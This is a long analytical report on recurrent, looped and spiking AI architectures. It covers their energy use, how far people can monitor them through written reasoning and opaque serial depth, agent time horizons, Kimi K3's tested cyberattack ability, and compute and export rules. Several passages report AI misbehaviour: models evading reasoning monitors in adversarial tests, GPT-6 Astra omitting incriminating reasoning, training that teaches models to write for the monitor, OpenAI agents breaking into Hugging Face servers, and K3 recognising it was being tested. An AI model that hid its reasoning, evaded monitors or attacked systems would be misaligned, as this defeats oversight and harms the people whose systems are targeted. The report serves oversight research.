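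They also trained a spiking network to recognise spoken keywords with e-prop, a learning rule that doesn't need to store the past. They report that training used 52 kilojoules on SpiNNaker2 and eight times as much, 419 kilojoules, on an Nvidia V100. It took 500 hours on SpiNNaker2 and two hours on the V100. These energy figures count idle power only in proportion to the share of each processor in use, which was 7.9% for SpiNNaker2 and 27% for the V100. With all the idle power included, their measurements give about 525 and 646 kilojoules, and most of the advantage disappears. Their method would be fair if other programs kept SpiNNaker2's remaining 140 cores busy.

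The results are more favourable for robots and other control tasks, where inputs arrive one at a time. In *Hardware-Aware Fine-Tuning of Spiking Q-Networks on the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Platform*, Arfa, Vogginger and Mayr (2025) used Q-learning to train small spiking networks on two standard control problems. The trained networks used up to 32 times less energy on SpiNNaker2 than on an Nvidia GTX 1650 and responded about as quickly.

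Moving data in and out of the chip can cancel such savings. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports that a simulation on SpiNNaker2 took only 0.3 to 0.8 millijoules, orders of magnitude less than on a conventional processor or graphics card. However, communicating with the chip took 10 to 100 times more energy than communicating with the conventional systems.

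### What a neuron count measures

The largest SpiNNaker2 system on sale in 2024 could simulate 10 billion neurons, about a tenth of the number in the human brain, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Brain-Inspired Computer Approaches Brain-Like Size*. Such figures count the simple neurons a machine could update quickly enough. They don't include the number of connections per neuron, though connections take most of the memory and computation.

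SpiNNaker2's current software for spiking networks keeps all weights in on-chip memory. At 16 bits per weight, 20 megabytes hold about 10 million synapses, or 66 for each of 150,000 neurons. The cortical model has about 3,900 per neuron. External memory could hold that many once the software supports it. The figure of 150,000 neurons also assumes time steps of 1 millisecond, while the cortical model uses steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

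Even a machine that reached its full count with realistic connections would not necessarily do anything that resembles thinking. Senk and colleagues say that the cortical model reproduces basic features of cortical activity, such as irregular firing at plausible rates, but that its explanatory scope is limited. They also note that a theory describing only the average behaviour of each group of neurons reproduces the main statistics of the model's activity. Giving all the synapses between two groups the same average weight leaves the measured correlations unchanged. The model's individual weights could therefore be almost anything with the right average, whereas a network that has learned something stores it in its particular weights.

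The recurrent language model has 3,450 units, about a twentieth as many as the cortical model. It can predict words because training set its weights for that purpose. Its small size limits what it can hold in its state, so the number of units matters, but only in a network whose connections do something useful.

Neuroscientists don't yet know how to specify such connections for a whole brain. In Scallan's interview *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (2026), Rhodes says the brain is hard to use as a blueprint because much about it is still not understood. He sees simulation partly as a way to learn more about it. Real-time speed is useful for that purpose because researchers can watch a simulated network change over hours, as in the 12-hour runs, and eventually connect one to a robot that has to respond to its surroundings.

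## Whether people can read and monitor what these systems compute

People cannot read a recurrent state or a train of spikes the way they read text. Today's language models write out their reasoning before answering a hard question, and the people responsible for these models read it, or have another model read it, to see what the model is about to do. Researchers call the extent to which this works monitorability. If a model could do the same reasoning inside its state, it might stop writing that text.

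### Why written reasoning helps overseers

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that written reasoning gives overseers an unusual opportunity to monitor AI systems, although some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, restate the argument for monitoring models through their written reasoning. Models learn from human writing, so they tend to use words in their ordinary sense, and people can follow what they write. On hard problems, a transformer also generally has to write out intermediate results, because one pass through its layers can perform only a limited number of successive steps, and a result from a late layer can return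 to the first layer only as a written token.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that gave models tasks they could do well only with written reasoning. The researchers then looked for ways to get the models past a monitor, and the models struggled to evade it. Written reasoning also helped investigators after a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt led an investigation for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and wrote that it would have been "greatly undermined" without the transcripts, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’*.

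The argument covers only behaviour that takes a lot of sequential reasoning. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) grant in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that models can do some harmful things without much of it. They hope that the most worrying plans, such as a strategy for gaining power later, need many rounds of revision and would therefore show up in the text.

### Measuring how much a model can compute without writing

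Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation a model can perform between two points that people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. Break the model's computation into simple operations on at most two numbers.
2. Mark the points that people can read, which for a transformer are its input, its output and each written token.
3. Find the longest chain of operations between marked points.

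The definition uses the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps, but adding pairs in parallel takes three, so the depth is three. Finding the shallowest circuit for a whole network is impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds.

For Gemma 3 27B, a Google transformer, the bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. It is 11,522 at 1,024 tokens and 11,662 at 131,072, so it rises by about 1% when the text is 128 times as long.

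Sheffield and colleagues' version, developed at Redwood Research, has a stricter rule for what counts as readable. The model must have learned to produce human-understandable output at that point, and nobody may have added new symbols to its vocabulary or trained it to treat the tokens as a code for something else. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not break the rule, even if it makes the text hard to follow. They defined it this way so that a company can calculate the depth before it trains a model. The depth therefore measures how much room there is for hidden reasoning, and a model with a low depth can still write misleading text.

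For an ordinary transformer, their approximation is

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the vectors and S the number of tokens, with each logarithm rounded up. A model with 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a million tokens has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 20 + 17) = 5,100.

Depth figures from different methods are not comparable. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 1,954 by the Redwood count, 4,490 by DeepMind's hand calculation and 5,728 by its automatic calculator. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest that companies that keep their designs secret report their depth as a multiple of a public model's.

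The depth of open-weight models has grown slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. Sheffield and colleagues project that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

### What each kind of recurrence adds

A transformer already passes a lot of information between tokens that never appears in its text, because its key-value cache holds vectors from every layer. A chain of computation can continue at later tokens through the cache, but it can only move up through the layers. This hidden computation is large, and most of it runs in parallel.

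The two groups seem to disagree about recurrence over the sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that depth in a recurrent network grows with the number of tokens, because each state depends on the one before, and they write that "we may want to avoid recurrent architectures". Sheffield and colleagues find only a moderate increase for Mamba and for delta-rule models such as Kimi K3. The difference comes from the update rule. An LSTM must run its steps in order, while a linear recurrence lets a processor combine a million decays in pairs, in about 20 rounds. Linearity lets these layers train in parallel and also keeps their hidden chains short.

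This shortcut adds more depth in Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention because they have to combine matrices instead of single numbers. With 128-number keys, each round takes about eight operations in sequence, so 20 rounds add roughly 160 to a layer's depth, compared with a depth of 85 for a whole layer of the 60-layer transformer above. Sheffield and colleagues call Kimi K3 somewhat concerning for this reason, though probably less so than a model that reached the same depth by stacking layers.

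The measure may understate the practical effect of recurrence. In the Olmo Hybrid experiments, small hybrids tracked long series of cup swaps better than small transformers. A model that tracks the cups in its state doesn't need to write out each arrangement, so a monitor would see less of the work even though the calculated depth is only moderately higher. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that theory about the shallowest possible circuit may not match what real networks do.

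Looping over depth adds hidden steps directly. Running the 60-layer model's layers twice doubles its depth to 10,200, an increase that would otherwise take three to four years at the projected rate. Adding more loops is also easier than training a deeper model.

The design of the cache can matter more than the number of loops. When Huginn overwrites the keys and values of earlier loops to save memory, an early loop on one token can use what a late loop produced on the previous token. A chain of computation can then continue through the loops again on the next token without passing through text. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that the depth of this chain grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Huginn's other variant, which starts each token from the previous token's final state, should have the same effect.

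Coconut feeds its final internal vector back in as the next input, so its total depth is the depth of one pass times the number of hidden steps.

Neither group analysed a spiking system, so what follows is an inference from their rules. The spikes in SpikingBrain round numbers within one token and add few steps, so its depth should be close to that of the same linear-attention model without spikes. But whether a spiking neuron with a reset fires depends on whether it fired before, so its steps form a chain. A controller that updates every millisecond takes 3.6 million steps in an hour and may write nothing. A long chain does not imply an ability to plan, however. The pole-balancing and control networks on Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 are tiny, and an overseer can judge them by what they do.

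| Design | Longest unwritten chain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | layers × a slowly growing factor | calculated bound |
| Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and hybrids | the same, with a larger factor | calculated bound |
| LSTM and similar networks | grows with every token | calculated bound |
| Looped transformer | one pass × number of loops | calculated bound |
| Looped transformer with a cache shared between loops | grows with every token | calculated bound |
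| Coconut | one pass × number of hidden steps | calculated bound |
| Spiking controller | grows with every time step | inferred from the LSTM |

All of these describe what the architecture permits, not whether a trained model uses the extra capacity to plan. The evidence so far suggests that looped models use little of it for long reasoning, since Huginn solved few mathematics problems unless it wrote out its steps.

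### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as describing "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths".

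Astra sometimes evaded monitoring in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI stresses that these were mostly adversarial tests and that Astra misbehaves less on its own. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the original argument, since hard tasks should still force a model to write out its reasoning.

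People disagree about whether Astra's reported use of recurrent depth caused the fall in monitorability. Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 paper and now a researcher at OpenAI, said that monitorability fell because the models had become more intelligent, not because their architecture changed, according to Gizmodo. Sheffield and colleagues find the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. They point out that Pachocki compared Astra's depth only with GPT-4's. OpenAI's models between the two may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

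Written reasoning can become less informative without any change to the architecture. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak lists as one cause training that rewards reasoning for looking good, which can teach a model to write for the monitor. Other kinds of training may put indirect pressure on the text. He still called a move to architectures that reason in their internal numbers "probably most worrying". That concern about future designs is compatible with his explanation of Astra. If he is right about Astra, limiting recurrence would not have prevented the decline in its written reasoning, and measuring opaque serial depth would not have given warning of it.

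### Reading the internal numbers directly

If the text becomes less useful, overseers could try to read the model's internal state with interpretability tools, but researchers developed most of these for transformers. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests three kinds of tool on recurrent language models, including Mamba and RWKV.

Contrastive activation addition records a model's internal vectors on opposite pairs of examples, such as a polite reply and a rude one, and adds the average difference to the model's vectors in later runs to steer its output. The tuned lens trains a small translator for each layer that turns the layer's intermediate vector into a guess at the next token. In another kind of study, researchers fine-tune a model to give wrong answers under certain conditions and test whether they can still recover the right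 ones from its internal vectors.

Most of these techniques worked on the recurrent models. Paulo and colleagues also improved some of them by using the compressed state, which gives some support to the idea that a compact state is easier to inspect than a long cache. The idea is attractive because a pure recurrent model holds everything it has kept of its input in one place of known size.

A cache has a separate entry for each token, so an auditor can tell where in the text an entry came from. A state blends its inputs, and different inputs can leave the same state, so an auditor cannot always tell which ones produced it. Even Mamba-3's state, at 25 megabytes, is far too large to read without tools. The improvement that Paulo and colleagues found shows that the state is useful to some tools, but it is not a direct comparison of how much an overseer can learn from a state and from a cache.

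In a hybrid, distant information may be mostly in the attention cache rather than the compact state. Qiao and colleagues found that attention layers did most of the long-range recall in the small hybrids they studied. If that holds for a model like Kimi K3, an auditor would need tools for reading both the state and the cache.

Looped models can make a prediction from the state after each loop, which should help people inspect them. Huginn's last two layers can do this because the model was trained with a random number of loops. But each readout shows only candidate next tokens, which reveal much less than a paragraph of reasoning would, and the earlier tests on Huginn showed that the result can depend on the decoding method.

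Simple classifiers called probes might do better, but their results can be misleading. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima used reinforcement learning to train a looped model with 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input leaked information about the reward. Probes on the state after every loop scored a perfect 1.0, but so did control probes on the model before this training and probes that saw only the input. A single bit recording whether the leak was present scored 0.99. The probes may only have detected something already in the input, so their scores aren't evidence about the reasoning in the loops.

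The readability of these states also affects a model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that people can't read. Google's DiffusionGemma writes a block of text in up to 48 refinement steps and passes internal vectors from one step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque serial depth at 1.1 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 transformer if people can read what passes between steps. If they can't, the depth is up to about 48 times as large, although the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps. Its developers argue that they can often work out what the vectors encode. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such methods can fully replace written reasoning and expect the methods to work less well on larger models. The same dispute would arise over a model that loops many times.

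None of these tests used a large spiking model. The tools should mostly work on SpikingBrain, because its spike counts convert exactly into integers and its memory is stored in ordinary linear-attention matrices. It is less clear how well they would work on a network that stores information in the timing of spikes or in potentials that persist between inputs. The tuned lens, for example, relies on a next-token prediction, which a robot controller doesn't make.

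### Commitments and proposals

OpenAI says that keeping written reasoning monitorable is a core goal of its research program. The Astra system card adds that the company "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that it does not define the limit. Olson's Bloomberg column *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma* reports that OpenAI has also restricted Astra's use of recurrent depth to keep its reasoning readable. The company also says that its results show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond written reasoning.

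Other statements from the industry are recommendations. Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. The remark by Brown-Cohen and colleagues about avoiding recurrence is a suggestion in a research paper, not a Google policy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls monitorability fragile in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) and recommends that developers create standard tests and publish their results.

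Such tests are still rough. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes prompting a capable language model to score another model's reasoning on legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning behind the answer). This takes few resources, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard a check of this kind as too weak to certify that reasoning is readable.

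*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* audits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind against four indicators and finds that none of the companies discloses all four. Two indicators, naturalness and faithfulness, concern the quality of the written reasoning. The other two, detection and uplift, concern how well monitoring works.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. This would include internal prototypes, because dropping a design early costs less than dropping it after a full training run. Outside evaluators would verify the figures by interviewing employees, so companies would not have to reveal their designs. Employees could also report concerns to the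 evaluators. Companies would disclose whether their agents exchange internal vectors with one another, let outsiders review their monitorability tests, and publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability.

A company may have to give up some efficiency to keep its models readable. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* calls this loss the "monitorability tax" and proposes that companies coordinate so that none has to accept it alone. For looping, the SMELT comparison suggests that the tax may be modest, since looping saved at most an estimated 18% of training computation. The tax could be much larger if a future model learns to reason well without text.

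People also disagree about what companies should promise. A company that promises to keep monitorability above a certain score can still choose any architecture, but the promise invites disputes over the test and gives the company a reason to game it. A ban on certain architectures is easier to check in advance, but it would not prevent a decline in monitorability caused by training. A reply in the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" is a popular term for unwritten reasoning) suggests combining the two approaches. Its writer would replace the target score with a duty to publish monitorability results, and argues that limiting architectures would give interpretability research more time.

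## Effects on long autonomous tasks, running costs and control of computing power

No published measurement shows that recurrence helps AI systems work alone for longer, though one might expect it to, since a system that keeps a reliable running state does not have to search its past at every step. The tasks that AI systems can complete have become much longer since 2023, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the architectures of the systems behind most of that growth. Kimi K3, the strongest open hybrid that outsiders have tested, does very well on long office tasks but much less well on long cyberattacks.

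### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in the time that skilled people need for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays experts in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed.
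2. An agent, which is a model plus a program that gives it tools, attempts each task six times.
3. A curve fitted to the results predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Such a curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where t is the human time, h the 50% horizon and k the steepness. With h = 16 hours and k = 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of 4-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks and a third of 32-hour tasks.

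The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count work as long if many workers could split it. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as one-hour tasks, as does a search for a few facts in ten million words. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

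Hybrid models with recurrent layers have their strongest results on long inputs. Reading a million tokens with a quarter of the memory helps with the ten-million-word search. Debugging needs an accurate account of a changing situation, which is closer to state tracking, and there is only weak evidence that recurrent layers improve state tracking in large models.

In May, when METR published its measurement for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it introduced in January 2026. That model's 80% time horizon is still within the reliable range, at about 4 hours according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam). Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The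 model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there was little left to set an upper limit.

The trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate. With the January suite, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are systematically wrong. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

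The same proportional increase in the horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

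METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work. They are all self-contained, METR (2026) notes, while most jobs that take people months require collaboration. Naam compares the horizons with records of real work inside two AI companies, where models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models.

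METR extended its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

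### Independent tests of Kimi K3

There appears to be no published time horizon for K3 or any other large hybrid. METR's log of measured models includes the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, but its last entry, from May 2026, predates K3 by two months. A time horizon for K3 would measure the whole system, including the program around the model, so it could not isolate the effect of the recurrent layers. Isolating that effect would require testing two versions of one model, with and without recurrence, in the same agent program.

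Other independent tests do involve long tasks. Artificial Analysis has a private benchmark of office work, in which agents read large sets of files and produce spreadsheets, presentations and designs, and it rates the results on the Elo scale used in chess. K3 scored 1543, behind Claude Fable 5 (1574) and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (1501) and Claude Opus 4.8 (1347). On the usual Elo formula, Fable 5 would win 54% of direct comparisons with K3, and K3 would win 76% against Opus 4.8. Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, scored only 816. K3's recurrent layers may have contributed to this large gain, but so may its new training recipe and much larger number of parameters.

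K3 did much worse on cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model in this field. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

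On a second test, in which models write exploits for known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, and its weights are public. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders.

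For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular tested a copy of K3 on its own machines. K3 did well on bounded technical tasks and was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack. Anzen Research, a little-known group, audited K3's behaviour and intentions and found that the model almost always recognised that it was being tested. Its rates of misaligned behaviour differed several-fold between two configurations, and some of the refusals came from the hosting company's filters.

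### How agents carry work forward

The agents in these tests can work for hours without depending on recurrence because a program calls the model repeatedly. Each call contains the instructions, the history so far and the result of the last action. The model replies with the next action, which the program carries out and adds to the history.

The history eventually fills the model's context, the most text it can take in at once (about a million tokens for K3). The program may then ask the model for a summary of the work so far and start a fresh context from it. The agent may also keep notes and plans in files to reread when needed, or search a store of earlier records.

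The table compares these methods with a recurrent state and with learning that changes the model's weights.

| Method | What it keeps | Can people read it? | Can they erase one item? | Does it last beyond the session? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History in the context | every token, until the context is full | yes | yes, but the model must reread what followed | if the program saves the text |
| Summary | what the model included | yes | yes | if the program saves the text |
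| Files and notes | what the agent wrote down | yes | yes | yes |
| Recurrent state | a fixed-size blend of the whole input | only with special tools | no, the model must reread the input without it | only if the server saves the numbers |
| Changed weights | diffuse traces of past input | only with special tools | not reliably, short of restoring an older copy | yes |

Summaries and recurrent states both lose information, but people can check a summary for what is missing. Suppose a user tells an agent at the start of a task not to touch a certain database, and a summary written three hours later omits the instruction. The agent may then damage the database, but a monitor could have caught the omission in time, and an investigator can still find it afterwards. If a recurrent state loses the same instruction, the monitor and the investigator have no text to check.

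Text also takes far less storage than a model's internal memory. Moonshot AI's K3 has a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, so three bytes are enough to identify each one, and a million tokens fit in 3 megabytes. K3's internal memory of the same text takes about 28 gigabytes, over 9,000 times as much, and no other model can use it. A note in a file still works after the developer replaces the model. Long-running agents therefore have good reason to keep their memories as text even when the underlying model is recurrent. Recurrence would mostly change how much they can do between notes.

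### Learning that changes the model during use

A recurrent state resets with each new conversation. Even in Gated DeltaNet, whose state updates are formally learning steps, the weights do not change, so the next user gets an identical model. Learning in the stronger sense would change the weights, so that one conversation could affect the next.

There is little evidence of this in deployed language models. None of the leading developers says that its released models change their weights while serving users, and K3's published weights are a fixed file. The closest practice is frequent retraining. In 2025 Cursor, which makes programming software, described training its code-completion model on whether users accepted or rejected suggestions, and releasing new versions within hours. Each version was still fixed while people used it. The networks that learned directly on Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2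 were tiny and did tasks such as balancing a pole.

If capable models learned during use, safety tests made before release would lose much of their value. The tests of K3 all apply to the same published weights, so users of any copy can learn something from one group's findings. With learning during use, the copies would become different from one another as they processed different inputs. Training to refuse harmful requests could wear off, since developers already know that a little further training can undo it. An attacker could also plant a lasting change through ordinary input.

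The measurements would also need redesigning. METR runs each task six times and treats the runs as independent, but an agent that learned from its first run would start the second with an advantage, so the order of the runs would affect the result.

Current tests could also underestimate a model that keeps learning while in use. METR compares its time horizons to what a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in the time, because neither the agents nor the people who set the task times know the project beforehand. An experienced employee does the same work much faster. Such a model would gain some of that experience on the job, so after six months it might perform well above its score on the day of release. Agents that keep notes already get a little of this benefit.

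Developers could limit the risk by saving copies of the weights, repeating the safety tests at intervals and restoring an older copy when a test fails. Restoring a copy would also erase anything useful the model had learned since that copy was saved, which gives companies a reason to put it off.

### What cheaper long contexts have changed

In principle, K3's recurrent layers make it cheaper to serve. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators. With 80 gigabytes each, these would have 5,120 gigabytes of memory, and the model's weights would take up about 1,400. The rest could hold the memory K3 needs for about 133 texts of a million tokens each, compared with 34 if K3 used compressed attention in every layer. The advantage is smaller for shorter texts.

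Agents get a larger saving from reusing earlier computation than from K3's layers, which can cut memory by a factor of 3.9 at most. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the history. If the server processed the whole history again at every step, it would process about 250 million tokens in total. If it saves its work after each step, it processes 1 million, a 250-fold reduction.

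Recurrence makes the reuse somewhat harder because the server has to save whole copies of the state. Saving K3's 232-megabyte state after each of the 500 steps would take 116 gigabytes, about four times the memory needed for the full text, so servers have to keep only some of the copies.

Prices so far show no clear effect of recurrence. Willison (2026) quotes Artificial Analysis's launch figures, in which K3 cost $0.94 per task, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04 and about half the cost of Opus 4.8. Any saving from recurrent memory should be largest on long tasks, but on the long office tasks Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task on average. The cost of a task also depends on how much the model writes and on the seller's margin, so these figures neither confirm nor rule out a saving.

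People are running agents more. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay, up 62% in a month. The top tenth used at least $23,000 worth a day. Agents' running time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same figures. If the $2,400 and the 5.7 days both describe a typical researcher, an hour of agent work costs about $50. Researchers are spending more because the agents succeed more often, not because prices have fallen. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power for three months to keep the agents.

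### Compute thresholds

Several laws identify powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would therefore cross the European threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Qwen2.5, a much smaller model, was trained on 18 trillion. SpikingBrain-76B has 12 billion active parameters and received about 150 billion tokens of further training, which comes to 1.1 × 10²² operations, or about a thousandth of the threshold.

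Conversion takes little compute because it starts from a model that someone else has already trained. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies a model counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. SpikingBrain's conversion would fall far below that threshold. The threshold makes sense as long as conversion slightly weakens a model, as it did with SpikingBrain, but a conversion that used equally little compute and made a model much better at long tasks would also fall below it.

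The AI Act counts floating-point operations, while the Californian law counts "integer or floating-point operations". The computation used to train a spiking network entirely with integer additions might therefore not count under the AI Act, however much it took. Nobody has trained a large model that way. SpikingBrain was trained in floating-point arithmetic, and its spikes were added afterwards.

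Looped models raise a more practical problem, because the thresholds cover the computation used to train a model but not the computation used to run it. A developer could train a looped model below the threshold and let users run it with more loops. Huginn and Ouro gained little from extra loops, so for now this adds little to what users can already get by letting an ordinary model write for longer.

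### Export rules and neuromorphic chips

The October 2023 version of the main American rule on AI chips restricts exports by "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number. The strictest category begins at 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips with high performance for their area. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000. Intel's figure of 20 quadrillion operations per second for Hala Point works out at 17 trillion per Loihi 2 chip. With 8-bit numbers, that gives a score of about 140, which includes many operations that the chip skips. The rule therefore does not cover Loihi 2, and it should not cover SpiNNaker2 either, which is much slower than an H100.

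An older set of controls fits neuromorphic hardware better. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls, lists neural network integrated circuits and "neural computers", and American and European rules include both entries. The rules define a neural computer by its ability to change the strength of its connections in response to earlier data, which on a plain reading describes a chip with on-chip learning such as Loihi 2. The entries set no minimum speed, so they could cover a chip with a tiny fraction of an H100's performance, which the 2023 rule would not. Regulators wrote them long before large language models, and they don't measure how capable a system running on such a chip would be.

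SpikingBrain was trained on MetaX processors that ran at nearly as large a share of their peak speed as Nvidia's A800s, which the United States barred from sale to China in 2023. The run shows that Chinese hardware and software can handle this kind of conversion. It is much weaker evidence that they can train a leading model from scratch, which takes about a thousand times as much computation and far more chips working together.

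Recurrence may slightly weaken one export control. In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need to read weights and key-value caches. A model with a smaller cache needs less of this memory to serve long texts. For K3 the saving is at most a factor of 3.9, and the weights still have to fit, so a smaller cache only stretches a limited supply.

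### Whether low-power chips hide capable systems

The models that researchers have measured on neuromorphic chips are thousands to millions of times smaller than K3.

| Model | Hardware | Parameters | K3 is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D image classifier | 1 Loihi 2 chip | 265,000 | 10.6 million |
| Event-based recurrent language model | 1 SpiNNaker2 chip | about 1.2 million | 2.3 million |
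| MatMul-free language model | 24 Loihi 2 chips | 370 million | 7,600 |
| Kimi K3 | 64 or more accelerators | 2.8 trillion | 1 |

Zhejiang University said that Darwin Monkey ran a DeepSeek model. If so, the third row may be out of date, but the university published no measurements to compare.

Power consumption is one of the signs by which outsiders can find large AI facilities, and at today's sizes, low-power neuromorphic chips would not make one easier to hide. The complete MatMul-free model, including the layers that turn tokens into vectors and back, would take 31 Loihi 2 chips instead of 24. At that density, K3 would need about 200 Hala Points, which could draw up to 520 kilowatts, while 64 H100s draw about 45 kilowatts at full power. The neuromorphic installation would be larger and more conspicuous, and would be built from chips that Intel supplies mainly to research partners.

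Regulators already cannot track small models, because anyone can download one and run it on a laptop. Neuromorphic chips could make it similarly hard to track models in robots, sensors and drones that work for months on a battery. Regulators would be unlikely to find such devices by their power draw, and the chips in them would fall far below the performance limits in the 2023 rule. The devices' abilities would depend on models of a few million parameters, which currently recognise gestures and sounds or control simple movements.
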